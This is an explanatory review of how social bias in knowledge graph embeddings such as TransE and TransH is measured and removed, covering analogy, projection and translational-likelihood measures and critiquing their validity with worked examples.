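# Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings with demographic seed terms, and whether the measures are valid

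## Knowledge graphs, their embeddings and how a bias test works

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Marie Curie, has occupation, chemist). Programs that make predictions from such a database work with numbers rather than names, so researchers represent every entity and relation as a vector, a list of between twenty and a thousand numbers. The full set of vectors is called a knowledge graph embedding.

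Word embeddings pick up social stereotypes from the text they are trained on. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, were the first to check whether the same happens with knowledge graphs. To run this kind of test, a researcher picks two categories to stand for two social groups, usually "male" and "female", and measures how far each occupation leans towards one or the other. It is unclear whether the result shows a social bias or just reflects who holds which job in the database.

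### Triples and the databases that hold them

Three public graphs appear often in this research. Volunteers and their bots have been building Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, since 2012, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Freebase was a similar community project that the company Metaweb started and Google later owned. Google closed it in 2016, but researchers kept using frozen extracts. DBpedia, a project of two German universities, takes its triples from Wikipedia, mostly from the fact boxes beside the articles.

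Marie Curie's record is a typical one. literarybibliography.eu's *Marie Curie* lists her gender, birthplace, husband and occupations in separate fields, much as Wikidata does, and each field turns into one or more triples:

- (Marie Curie, sex or gender, female)
- (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw)
- (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie)
- (Marie Curie, has occupation, physicist)
- (Marie Curie, has occupation, chemist)

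"Female" and "chemist" are entities in the graph, just as Curie is, so each gets its own vector, which makes the bias tests possible.

No graph of this kind is complete. In *Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, a survey from December 2023, Biswas, Kaffee and colleagues give the example of a DBpedia extract in which the actor Daniel Craig has a birthplace but no nationality. Filling such a gap is called link prediction, and it can only be an informed guess. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016) point out in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* that somebody born in Athens need not be Greek. A method that predicts nationality from birthplace because the two usually go together will also predict occupation from gender, if those two go together in the data.

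### Training on true and corrupted triples

An embedding starts as random numbers. The researcher chooses a score function, a formula that uses the vectors of a head, a relation and a tail to score how likely the triple is to be true. Training adjusts the vectors until the triples in the graph score higher than false ones.

The graph holds only facts, so the false triples used in training have to be generated. The usual method comes from *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the TransE model. This method replaces either the head or the tail of a true triple, never both, with a random entity. For example, (Marie Curie, has occupation, chemist) might become (Marie Curie, has occupation, jockey) or (Warsaw, has occupation, chemist). Nobody checks that the corrupted triple is false. If the random entity is a job that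 Curie held but the editors never entered, training treats that true fact as false and lowers its score.

TransE treats a relation as a step through space. Starting from the head and adding the relation should land close to the tail, and the score is the distance by which it misses, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

For each pair of a true and a corrupted triple, the training penalty is γ + d(true) − d(corrupted), or zero if this is negative, where d is the distance and γ is a fixed margin. A pair therefore stops changing the vectors once the true triple's distance is smaller than the corrupted triple's by more than γ.

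Fisher and colleagues use TransE with a dot product in place of the distance (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results):

f(h, r, t) = (h + r) · t

The two forms are close relatives. Squaring the distance gives

‖h + r − t‖² = ‖h + r‖² + ‖t‖² − 2(h + r) · t

Bordes and colleagues keep every entity vector at length 1. The first two terms on the right are then the same for every possible tail of a given head and relation, so only the dot product affects the ranking. Without the length rule, the forms can rank tails differently, because among tail vectors that point roughly the right way, a longer one gets a larger dot product. Two studies that report results "for TransE" may therefore have used models that rank occupations differently.

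Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, replaced the addition with multiplication. In their model, DistMult, the score is a sum over the dimensions:

f(h, r, t) = Σ rᵢ hᵢ tᵢ

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so (Curie, has occupation, chemist) and (chemist, has occupation, Curie) always get the same score. Trouillon and colleagues showed the cost of this on a small artificial graph of 30 entities and two relations, one that always runs both ways and one that never does. DistMult predicted only the two-way relation correctly. Their own model, ComplEx, repairs the fault with complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part:

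f(h, r, t) = Re(Σ rᵢ hᵢ t̄ᵢ)

Re keeps the real part, and the bar flips the sign of the tail's imaginary part. In one dimension, with r = i, h = 1 and t = i, the score is i × 1 × (−i) = 1. Swapping head and tail changes it to i × i × 1 = −1. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) also uses complex numbers, but each relation rotates the head vector, and the score is again a distance, here between the rotated head and the tail.

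DistMult's failure to distinguish a triple from its reverse matters less for occupations, since reversed triples such as "chemist" having the occupation "Curie" don't need to be tested. Yang and colleagues compared DistMult with TransE on FB15k, a Freebase extract with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. The correct entity was among the model's top ten answers 57.7% of the time with DistMult and 53.9% with TransE.

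### A link prediction by hand

Two dimensions are enough to follow a prediction from start to finish. Suppose training has given Curie the vector (1, 0) and "has occupation" the vector (−0.9, 0.9). The numbers are invented. Adding them gives (0.1, 0.9), the point where TransE looks for her occupation. With three candidates, all of length 1, the sums come out like this:

| Candidate | Vector | Distance from (0.1, 0.9) | Dot product with (0.1, 0.9) | Distance from Curie's own vector |
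|---|---|---|---|---|
| physicist | (0, 1) | 0.14 | 0.90 | 1.41 |
| chemist | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| singer | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.66 | −0.46 | 0.63 |

Suppose the graph lists Curie as a physicist, and the researcher has removed the chemist triple to test whether the model can recover it. Both forms of TransE rank physicist first, chemist second and singer far below. Since physicist is also correct, chemist should not be penalized for ranking below it. Bordes and colleagues therefore also report a filtered ranking, which leaves out every other triple known to be true, and here chemist ranks first. Researchers run thousands of such tests and report the average rank of the correct answer or the share of tests in which it ranks in the top ten.

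The last column of the table runs in the opposite order, with Curie's own vector closest to "singer" and furthest from "physicist". Someone who measured plain distances between people and jobs would conclude that this embedding links Curie with singing, although "singer" comes last in the prediction.

### Where the embeddings are in use

Besides link prediction, Biswas and colleagues say these vectors are used for recommendation, question answering, semantic search and sorting entities into types. They also name Google, eBay, Amazon and Uber as companies with their own knowledge graphs. Those graphs are private, so outsiders cannot test them for bias, and it is hard to tell how many products today depend on vectors like TransE's.

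In October 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata, opened a public vector search over Wikidata's contents, built with the companies Jina.AI and DataStax. Users type a query in plain language, and AI systems can connect through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. The search uses a different kind of vector from TransE's. It finds entries that match a query and does not rate triples as true or false, so a bias result for TransE may not hold for it.

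### The four choices in a bias test

Testing an embedding for bias with seed terms requires four choices: which seeds represent the social groups, which attribute terms to test (nearly always occupations), which formula turns the vectors into a score, and what score counts as bias. This design comes from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures associations between words and predates bias tests on knowledge graphs. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published WEAT in 2017 in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

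They modelled it on a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test of 1998. People in that experiment sort words into paired categories as fast as they can, and they are quicker when a pairing feels natural to them, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. WEAT swaps reaction time for the cosine between two word vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. For a word w and two sets of seeds A and B, the association is

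s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The test then takes two sets of words, X and Y, and compares their associations:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

This effect size cannot exceed 2. To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the words between X and Y in every possible way and counts how often a shuffled split gives a larger difference than the real one.

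The same three researchers had set out the details in a draft a year earlier. There Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, took eight male seeds ("male", "man", "boy", "brother", "he", "him", "his", "son") and eight female counterparts, and compared eight mathematical words with eight from the arts. The word vectors came from GloVe, a model trained on a crawl of the web of 840 billion words. Female terms leaned towards the arts with an effect size of 1.06. With first names as the groups, and career words against family words, it was 1.81. (The vocabulary varies between papers. The draft calls the gender words "attributes", where work on knowledge graphs often calls them seeds and keeps "attribute" for the occupation.)

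All four choices can cause problems. A test finds only the biases its designer thought to look for, and *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an expert in the United States who never thinks of caste and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. The embedding's vocabulary can also limit the attribute terms. GloVe had no vectors for phrases, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and drop occupations they could not reduce to one word. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the WEAT formula systematically overestimates bias.

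The rule for calling a result biased may be the weakest part of the test. In psychology, a small p-value means that the pattern would probably appear again with other people. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their "subjects" are words, so a low p-value in their test shows that the difference between two chosen word lists is unlikely to be due to how the words were divided between them. It does not show that the association is large enough to harm anyone.

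### Why an entity vector is not a word vector

Running WEAT on a knowledge graph embedding is not enough, because entity vectors and word vectors represent different things. A word vector summarises the contexts in which a word appears in text. It combines all the word's meanings, so the name "Will" and the verb "will" can interfere with each other. An entity vector summarises triples from a graph that keeps meanings separate. For example, Wikidata has one entry for Elvis Presley the singer and another for his album of the same name.

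Knowledge graph tests also use different seeds. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used sets of words because comparing two single words is noisy. In a knowledge graph, the seed is normally one entity, such as "female", so there is nothing to average over and anything unusual about its vector directly affects the score.

Fisher and colleagues' main objection is that a knowledge graph model combines an entity with a relation before predicting, so it does not predict from the distance between two entities. In the Curie example, the nearest occupation was the worst prediction. The same applies to the seeds. If a man p is a chemist, TransE training pulls p + r(gender) towards "male" and p + r(occupation) towards "chemist". The vector for "chemist" minus the vector for "male" should therefore be roughly r(occupation) − r(gender), which does not require "chemist" to lie near "male". Fisher and colleagues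 expect the mismatch between distance and prediction to be worse in models such as ComplEx and RotatE, which do more to the head vector than add a relation vector to it.

### Bias, harm, reliability and validity

"Bias" has at least two meanings in this literature. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use it for any regularity that a machine picks up from data, including harmless ones about flowers, and keep the word "prejudice" for the harmful kind. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, defines social bias more narrowly, as a systematic and unfair difference in how a system represents members of some groups compared with others. No formula on vectors can determine whether such a difference is unfair.

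Their example is the American presidency. A graph that lists only male presidents is accurate, but a model that infers from it that a woman cannot become president is wrong about the law and unfair to women. The graph also may not be an accurate sample of the world. About 70% of the people in Wikidata, for example, are male.

Kraft and Usbeck also distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, for instance when a recruiting system passes over qualified women. Representational harm covers insult, distortion and omission. The fact-checking case that worries Fisher and colleagues looks like representational harm, at least at first. If an embedding is used to vet new triples before they enter a database, and it gives female politicians lower scores than male ones, true facts about women are less likely to be added. This omission could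 lead to allocational harm if the database is later used to distribute opportunities.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when choices that should not matter change, such as the random starting numbers or a near-synonym among the seeds. The word tests did fairly well in one respect. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored occupations for gender with GloVe and again with word2vec, a different model trained on news text, and the scores correlated at 0.88. Knowledge graph embeddings may be more sensitive to such choices. Bordes and colleagues reported that TransE put the right entity in its top ten in 47.1% of cases on FB15k, while Yang and colleagues got 53.9% with the same model and data. Yang and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to a different optimiser, the routine that adjusts the numbers during training. These figures measure accuracy, but bias scores come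 from the same vectors and could shift just as easily.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the abstract thing, or construct, it is supposed to capture, in a meaningful and useful way. Here the construct is social bias. One way to check a measure is to compare it with outside data. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared the gender scores of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in those jobs in official American statistics for 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. The scores therefore track employment, and the researchers present the result as a sign that the vectors hold accurate information about the world. The same correlation could support the claim that the measure works or the claim that it measures something other than prejudice. The link to psychology is also open to dispute. According to *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*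 (2019), WEAT mixes the attitudes people would openly state with the ones they hold without noticing, and captures neither properly.

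## Analogies and a gender direction: Bourli and Pitoura's study of Wikidata

Researchers who suspect gender bias in a knowledge graph embedding can check the triples it was trained on. Styliani Bourli and Evaggelia Pitoura, computer scientists at the University of Ioannina in Greece, did this in a short 2020 paper, *Bias in knowledge graph embeddings*. They counted how many men and women hold each occupation in Wikidata, scored the occupation vectors for gender, and compared the results. Bourli's 2021 master's thesis, which has the same title, describes the method at length and changes one of the formulas.

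### Bias in the counts

The bias of an occupation o in the data is the share of men who hold it minus the share of women who hold it:

φ(o) = Pr(o | male) − Pr(o | female)

A positive value means that the occupation leans male, but an occupation can lean female even when most of its holders are men. In Bourli's example, a graph has 1,000 men and 100 women, and 90 of the men and 80 of the women do a certain job. The job counts as female because 80% of the women do it and only 9% of the men, which gives a φ of −0.71. The distinction matters in Wikidata because men far outnumber women there.

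The full Wikidata extract had 68.9 million triples, too many for the available computer. Bourli kept the occupations with more than 500 holders, the holders whose gender Wikidata records, and all other triples about those people. That left 16.4 million triples and 268 relations, with 1,681,901 men and 336,187 women. Of the 500 occupations, 275 lean male, 146 lean female and 79 are close enough to zero to count as neutral. The values furthest from zero in each direction are 0.092 for association football player and −0.156 for actor.

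A difference between shares can be large only for common jobs. An occupation with 600 women and no men would score about −0.002, much closer to zero than the score for actor. Bourli considered using the ratio of the two shares but rejected it for two reasons. The first was a worked example that contains an error. Her formula gives the second job in the example 0.875, not 0.125 as she wrote, and with the correct value the ratio and the difference rank the two jobs in the same order. The second was that, in artificial graphs, embeddings tended to exaggerate gender most for popular occupations. She therefore chose the measure of bias in the data partly by looking at how embeddings behave, which makes any later agreement between that measure and the embeddings a little less impressive.

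### The analogy test

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues introduced analogy tests for bias in word embeddings in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). The researcher takes two seeds, a and b, and looks for two attribute terms, x and y, that differ from each other in the same direction as the seeds do. Kraft and Usbeck give Bourli and Pitoura's version as

S(x, y) = cos(a + r − b, x + r − y)

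where r is the vector for "has occupation". On TransE vectors the top result was "woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson".

The r in this formula is a problem because adding the same vector to both differences makes them more alike. Suppose a − b is (1, 0) and x − y is (0, 1). They are at right angles, so their cosine is 0 and the occupations are unrelated to gender. Adding r = (2, 2) to each raises the cosine to 0.92. Even if x − y is (−1, 0), the opposite of a − b, the cosine with r added is 0.87. The ranking of pairs may still carry information, but a high score on its own means little.

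Bourli's thesis leaves r out and uses cos(a − b, x − y), which is easier to defend for TransE. If a woman p is a model and a man q is an engineer, "model" minus "engineer" should be roughly p − q, because TransE adds r to both people's vectors and the subtraction cancels it. The gender relation cancels in the same way, so "female" minus "male" should also be roughly p − q, and the two differences can be compared.

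With this version, the best TransE pairs were model and film director (0.91), model and engineer (0.91), and model and businessperson (0.89). "Model" appears in four of the top five pairs with TransE and in all five with TransH, a variant that gives each relation its own plane and projects entities onto it before adding the relation vector. The lists therefore provide a good deal of information about the vector for "model" but little about the other 499 occupations.

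To admit only related occupations, Bourli required the distance between x and y to be less than 2. This limit excludes almost nothing, because two vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. It admits even dentist and carpenter, her own example of unrelated jobs, which she reports as 1.4 apart.

Analogies also have a more general problem. *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020) pointed out that the usual programs exclude any word already in the question. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", such a program cannot return "doctor", so it returns some other job, which then looks like evidence of bias. Fisher and colleagues mention these shortcomings in arguing for a different measure. The pair version has the same fault. If x and y are the same occupation, their difference is zero and has no direction, so "woman is to engineer as man is to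 engineer" can never come up, and the top result is always a pair of different jobs, however neutral the embedding is.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had people rate the analogies, to separate stereotypes from pairs in which a difference of gender is appropriate, such as "sister" and "brother". Bourli and Pitoura did not. Kraft and Usbeck note that some of Bourli and Pitoura's high-ranking results, like "Japanese entertainer" against "businessperson", do not look especially stereotyped. A clearer example is the thesis's top analogy for religion, "Judaism is to rabbi as Catholicism is to pope". Its cosine score is 0.71, the same as that of the top TransH analogy for gender, model and businessperson, even though only Catholics become pope and anyone can run a business.

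### Projecting occupations onto the gender direction

The second measure needs no analogy pairs. Bourli and Pitoura subtract the vector for "male" from the vector for "female" to get a gender direction d, and score each occupation by the length of its projection onto d. If d has length 1, this is the absolute value of the dot product o · d. The occupation counts as male or female depending on which seed vector it has the higher cosine similarity with. Studies of word embeddings usually build the direction from several pairs, such as father and mother or brother and sister. Bourli and Pitoura think one pair is enough in a knowledge graph, because every man or woman has a triple linking them to "male" or "female" respectively.

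The projection is better justified as a measure than a plain distance between vectors. In the dot-product form of TransE, a person p gets the score (p + r) · o for occupation o. Moving p a small step along d changes the score by the size of the step times o · d. The projection therefore measures how a change of gender, as the embedding represents it, would affect the prediction. Fisher and colleagues measure much the same thing by moving people's vectors, but Bourli and Pitoura's method is faster because it does not have to go through millions of people. The argument does not apply to TransH, where Bourli and Pitoura take d from the plane for gender, while predictions of occupation use another plane.

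Oddly, the TransH projections are the ones that match the counts:

| Ranked by | Most male | Most female |
|---|---|---|
| Counts (φ) | association football player, politician, university teacher | actor, singer, model |
| TransE projection | bishop, antiquarian, archbishop | softball player, netballer, glamour model |
| TransH projection | association football player, politician, American football player | actor, singer, athletics competitor |

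Bourli measured the correlation between projection and φ separately for male-leaning and female-leaning occupations. With TransH it was 0.86 and 0.87. With TransE it was close to zero, at −0.14 and −0.07. She attributes the TransE result to the model's known weakness with relations in which one person has many tails, or many people share one tail. That may be right, but the lists suggest a simpler explanation, that the TransE projection may be following the ratio of the two shares, the measure Bourli had rejected. Bishops are nearly all men and netballers nearly all women, though neither job is common. She does not report the correlation with that ratio.

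The average TransE projections are also small, at 0.14 for female-leaning occupations, 0.07 for male-leaning ones and 0.06 for neutral ones. The vectors have 100 dimensions. If they also have length 1, a random direction would give an average projection of about 0.08, so the average for the 275 male-leaning occupations is no larger than would be expected by chance. A quarter of these occupations are closer to "female" than to "male".

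### How Bourli tested for amplification

Kraft and Usbeck single out Bourli and Pitoura as the only researchers in their survey who compared the bias of a model with the frequencies in the graph, and who showed that the model had amplified it. The test in the thesis uses predictions. For a given occupation, the embedding ranks people by how likely they are to hold it. Bourli takes the top K and compares the share of men among them with the share of men among the people who hold the job in the data. If 80% of holders are men and nine of the top ten are men, the excess is 10 percentage points. She did this for the five most male and the five most female occupations. The table shows the average excess of men in the male occupations and of women in the female ones, in percentage points:

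| Model and group | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, men | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| TransE, women | 16.0 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| TransH, men | −6.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| TransH, women | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

Five top-ten lists hold only 50 names, so the 2.0 for men with TransE is about one extra man, and the 16.0 for women is about eight extra women. With TransH, men fall short of their expected share in three of the four columns. Bourli gives no margins of error for these figures. Her conclusion that embeddings amplify bias "in many cases" is fair, but the table does not support a general claim that they do.

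Ranking alone can also produce an excess. Suppose nine in ten holders of a job are men, men are more likely than women to hold it, and the model has no information about the candidates except their gender. It will rank every man above every woman, so the top ten will all be men, when nine would match the data. A cut-off list can therefore exaggerate the imbalance even if the vectors describe the data correctly.

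A similar comparison on other data gave the opposite result. In *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021) examined the top 100 predictions for five occupations in Wikidata12k, a small extract with 4,905 men and 717 women. With TransE, women made up a larger share of the predictions than of the data for all five occupations. Among politicians, for instance, they made up 13.4% of the data and 20.0% of the predictions. In the four occupations held mostly by men, the embedding slightly reduced the imbalance. Whether TransE amplifies bias seems to depend on the graph, the occupations and the length of the list.

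### Subtracting the gender direction

Bourli and Pitoura also tried to remove the bias. They subtract the projection from each occupation vector:

o′ = o − λ(o · d)d

Setting λ = 1 removes all of an occupation vector's component along the gender direction d, and λ = 0.5 removes half. With λ = 1, the average projection falls to 0.0 for male, female and neutral occupations alike, and Bourli concludes that the bias information is gone. But the subtraction guarantees this result, because the new projection is o · d − o · d, which is zero for every occupation and for any direction of length 1, including one that has nothing to do with gender.

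The second check is hardly more independent than the first. After removal, each group of occupations has the same average cosine with "male" as with "female". But removal makes o′ · d zero, so the dot products of o′ with the two seeds must be equal, and so must the cosines if the seed vectors have the same length.

The effect on accuracy was not fixed in advance. For the 40 most gender-biased occupations, the share of tests with the right answer in the top ten fell from 0.76 to 0.71 with TransE and from 0.79 to 0.77 with TransH. The gender component had therefore been helping both models recover true facts. Some loss is expected when the test triples come from the same lopsided graph as the training triples, so a small drop does not count against the method. But the drop suggests that the projection partly measures accurate information about who holds which job in Wikidata.

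Bourli's most telling check used clusters. On FB13, a Freebase extract with 316,232 triples, she grouped the occupations by the similarity of their vectors and looked at whether people of one religion, nationality or ethnicity were concentrated in some of the groups. After removal with λ = 0.8 the clusters were fairer, but she found that many unfair ones remained. (A fifth of the projection was still there, which may account for some of this.)

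*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) had reported the same pattern in word vectors. Gonen and Goldberg examined embeddings that had been debiased, some of them with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues that Bourli and Pitoura adapted. Words that had leaned female before debiasing still clustered together, and so did words that had leaned male. For example, "nurse" may lose its component along the gender direction but stay close to other jobs that people associate with women. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods mostly hide the bias, so that it no longer shows up on the measure used to define it.

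Entity vectors probably have the same problem, because many parts of a graph carry information about gender. In *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020) found that they could still predict people's gender from vectors trained without the gender triples. A single direction between "male" and "female" is unlikely to capture all of that information.

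### Adversarial filters and balanced data

Arduini and colleagues therefore changed the vectors of people but not those of occupations. They trained two small neural networks against each other. One, the filter, alters a person's vector as little as possible, while the other learns to predict the person's gender from the altered vector. Their data was a hand-cleaned DBpedia extract about Americans, with roughly 200,000 triples and 44 occupations.

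Arduini and colleagues tested the filtering by training new classifiers on the filtered vectors. Classifiers guessed gender correctly 67% to 68% of the time before filtering and 44% to 54% afterwards, where 50% is chance. Accuracy at predicting occupation stayed at 48% to 49% with TransH, but fell from 49% to between 41% and 44% with TransD, a more elaborate relative of TransH. They nevertheless describe occupation prediction as unharmed.

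This is a better test than a projection that must be zero, but it measures only whether a particular kind of classifier can recover gender. Radstok and colleagues object to this sort of debiasing because a more powerful classifier might still succeed, and there is some reason to think it would. If a classifier can still tell from a filtered vector that somebody works as a model, and most models in the graph are women, it can also infer something about gender. A chance-level score may therefore reflect the limits of the classifier.

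Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, applied debiasing earlier, during training. As Kraft and Usbeck describe the method, it penalises the model when its predictions about a sensitive attribute differ from a chosen target, such as an equal probability for every religion. Some bias remained, probably because other information in the vectors still indicated the same attribute. Equal probabilities for religion are therefore poor evidence that predictions about occupation no longer depend on religion. Kraft and Usbeck think the limits of the bias measures make it hard to judge whether any debiasing works.

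Radstok and colleagues would rather change the data. They added women from the full Wikidata to Wikidata12k, raising their number from 717 to 3,610, with the aim of making men and women roughly equal in the five most common occupations. They then retrained TransE and DistMult and took the top 100 predictions again. The table gives the share of women:

| Occupation | Balanced data | TransE predictions | DistMult predictions |
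|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 33.9% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| Writer | 34.7% | 74.7% | 61.0% |
| Actor | 56.7% | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| Football player | 49.5% | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| Physicist | 26.5% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

More women in the data led to more women in the predictions, but for most occupations the predictions overshot. The gap between data and predictions is much wider than it was before balancing. Radstok and colleagues attribute this to greater variance in the predictions. But variance should push some shares down as well as up, and all ten predicted shares are above those in the data. The results for football players are the strangest, with two models trained on the same near-even data predicting 92% and 50% women.

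They also suggest that the surplus of women makes the models less biased than the data. That conflicts with their own rule, under which a model is biased if either gender is consistently more common in its predictions than in the data. Whether a model counts as biased depends on whether its predictions are compared with an even split or with the data. TransE's 47% for politicians is close to an even split but 13 points above the share of women among the politicians in the graph.

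## Moving a person's vector towards "male": the measure of Fisher and colleagues

Fisher and colleagues, four researchers at Amazon Alexa in Cambridge, published their study a year before Bourli and Pitoura. They used the model's predictions to test whether an embedding gives a person a higher score for an occupation purely because of the person's gender. Their measure moves a person's trained vector slightly so that the model rates the person as more male, then records which occupations become more likely. Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, call this translational likelihood. Under the published formulas, the measure gives the same result for every person.

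### From distances to the Obamas

Fisher and colleagues accept that distances between vectors can reveal bias in word embeddings, but they reject this measure for knowledge graphs because the occupation nearest to a person may not be the one the model predicts, as in the Curie example. They therefore turned to the score function. In their first attempt, they took Barack Obama's score for every occupation in Wikidata and subtracted Michelle Obama's. The largest positive differences were supposed to mark male occupations, and the largest negative ones female occupations.

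The results made little sense. "Zoologist" came out as the most male occupation and "lawyer" as the most female, although Wikidata had 55,205 male lawyers and 5,691 female ones. "Military commander" was among the 20 most female occupations, although Wikidata had 1,077 male commanders and no female ones. Fisher and colleagues tried again with Donald and Melania Trump. Only three of the 20 most male occupations reappeared (zoologist, entomologist and ornithologist) and only one of the 20 most female (editor). A person's vector reflects every triple about that person, so the difference between a husband's vector and his wife's reflects much besides gender.

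Averaging over many such pairs would reduce the noise, but Fisher and colleagues decided against it because they wanted to isolate the effect of gender. Wikidata has far more male military commanders than female ones, so the average man would score higher for that job simply because the model gives real commanders a high score for their own occupation.

### The update and the score

Their solution keeps the person and changes only the gender. Write p for the person's vector, g for the vector of the gender relation, r for the vector of "has occupation", and f for the score function. The first step is to compare the person's scores for the two seeds:

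m = f(p, g, male) − f(p, g, female)

The gradient ∂m/∂p is the direction in which p has to move for m to rise fastest. The person takes a small step that way:

p′ = p + α ∂m/∂p

The number α sets the size of the step, and Fisher and colleagues use 0.01 throughout. This is an ordinary training step on two triples, one saying that the person is male and the other that the person is female, with the second pushed down instead of up. The bias score of an occupation o is the change in its score, averaged over all J people in the graph:

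b(o) = (1/J) Σ [f(p′, r, o) − f(p, r, o)]

A positive score means that moving people's vectors towards "male" makes the occupation more likely. For the female list, Fisher and colleagues swap the seeds and run the procedure again. The method needs no retraining or changes to the data, so it works on embeddings that somebody else has trained.

### Occupations in Wikidata and Freebase

For Wikidata, Fisher and colleagues trained TransE vectors of 200 numbers, with 1,000 corrupted triples for every true one. They used PyTorch-BigGraph, a Facebook library for very large graphs, and measured similarity with the dot product. According to PyTorch-BigGraph's *Related works*, the dot product is much faster than a distance at this scale, because a single matrix multiplication can compare every vector in one set with every vector in another.

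The table shows some of the top 20 occupations on each side. Scores in the female rows come from the run with the seeds swapped, so they are positive too.

| Occupation | List | Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military commander | male | 0.128 | 1,077 | 0 |
| Banker | male | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 |
| Engineer | male | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 |
| Priest | male | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 |
| Nun | female | 0.174 | 8 | 1,754 |
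| Homekeeper | female | 0.120 | 1 | 322 |
| Activist | female | 0.110 | 1,344 | 2,102 |
| Nurse | female | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 |

This is much more plausible than the Obama lists, and "military commander" is now on the male side. Fisher and colleagues describe the correlation between scores and counts as strong, but they give no figure for it. They also point out an exception, which is that "banker" scores higher than "priest", although men outnumber women by only 24 to 1 among bankers and by 81 to 1 among priests. They do not explain it, and remark that the cause is hard to diagnose in a graph where everything is connected. Similarly, on the female side, "activist" scores slightly above "nurse", although women outnumber men by less than 2 to 1 among activists and by 9 to 1 among nurses.

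Training ComplEx on all of Wikidata would have taken too much computing power, so Fisher and colleagues trained it on FB3M, an extract from Freebase. "Detective", held by 27 men and 2 women, scored 0.163 on the male side, and "nurse", held by 185 women and 20 men, scored 0.152 on the female side. Some of the other results are odd. The occupation with the highest male score is identified only by a Freebase code, and "memoirist" is among the 20 most female occupations although 35 of its 65 holders are men.

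The appendix has TransE results for FB3M as well, which makes it possible to compare two models on the same graph. The two lists of the 20 most female occupations have 12 entries in common, among them nurse, fashion model and ballet dancer. The two male lists share only four: baseball umpire, trombonist, mafioso and statistician. Which occupations count as the most male therefore depends heavily on the choice of model. (Several of the appendix tables seem to have their count columns swapped. One gives 20 female nurses and 185 male ones, the reverse of the main table.)

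### "Publisher" as a Jewish occupation

The same procedure works for any pair of seeds. With "Catholic" and "Islam", most of the top occupations in Wikidata are religious offices, but "terrorist" also appears on the Islam side. With "United Kingdom" and "United States", the highest-scoring occupations are "civil servant" and "professional wrestler".

Fisher and colleagues give most attention to comparing the ethnicities "Jewish" and "African American". Their measure links "economist" and "entrepreneur" to "Jewish", and "rapper" and "boxer" to "African American". It also links "publisher" to "Jewish", with a score of 0.122, even though Wikidata has 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. Fisher and colleagues conclude that their measure can find biases that a simple count would miss.

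The example does not support this well, because the two groups differ so much in size. Fisher and colleagues mention in a footnote that Wikidata had 16,280 people with the ethnicity "African American" and 1,588 with "Jewish". Publishers therefore make up 1.0% of the Jewish entries and 0.1% of the African American ones. A count that adjusts for group size, like Bourli and Pitoura's φ, would also have classed "publisher" as a Jewish occupation.

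Of the 40 occupations in the two lists, 37 are on the side where they are more common as a share of the group. The other three are better evidence for the claim:

| Occupation | List | Score | Share of Jewish entries | Share of African American entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurateur | Jewish | 0.089 | 0.06% (1 person) | 0.13% (21 people) |
| Pornographic actor | African American | 0.103 | 0.57% (9 people) | 0.37% (61 people) |
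| Academic | African American | 0.098 | 0.38% (6 people) | 0.31% (51 people) |

Here the embedding contradicts the data, and one result is an ugly stereotype. But the Jewish shares are based on one, nine and six people, so chance could easily explain all three.

### What the score reduces to

With the dot-product form of TransE, the bias score has a very short formula. The score function is f(h, r, t) = (h + r) · t, so the comparison of the two seeds becomes

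m = (p + g) · male − (p + g) · female = (p + g) · (male − female)

The gradient with respect to p is just male − female, and the person moves to

p′ = p + α(male − female)

The change in the score of occupation o is then

(p′ + r) · o − (p + r) · o = α(male − female) · o

The expression no longer contains the person p or either relation. Its value is therefore the same for every person in the graph, and the average over all of them equals that value.

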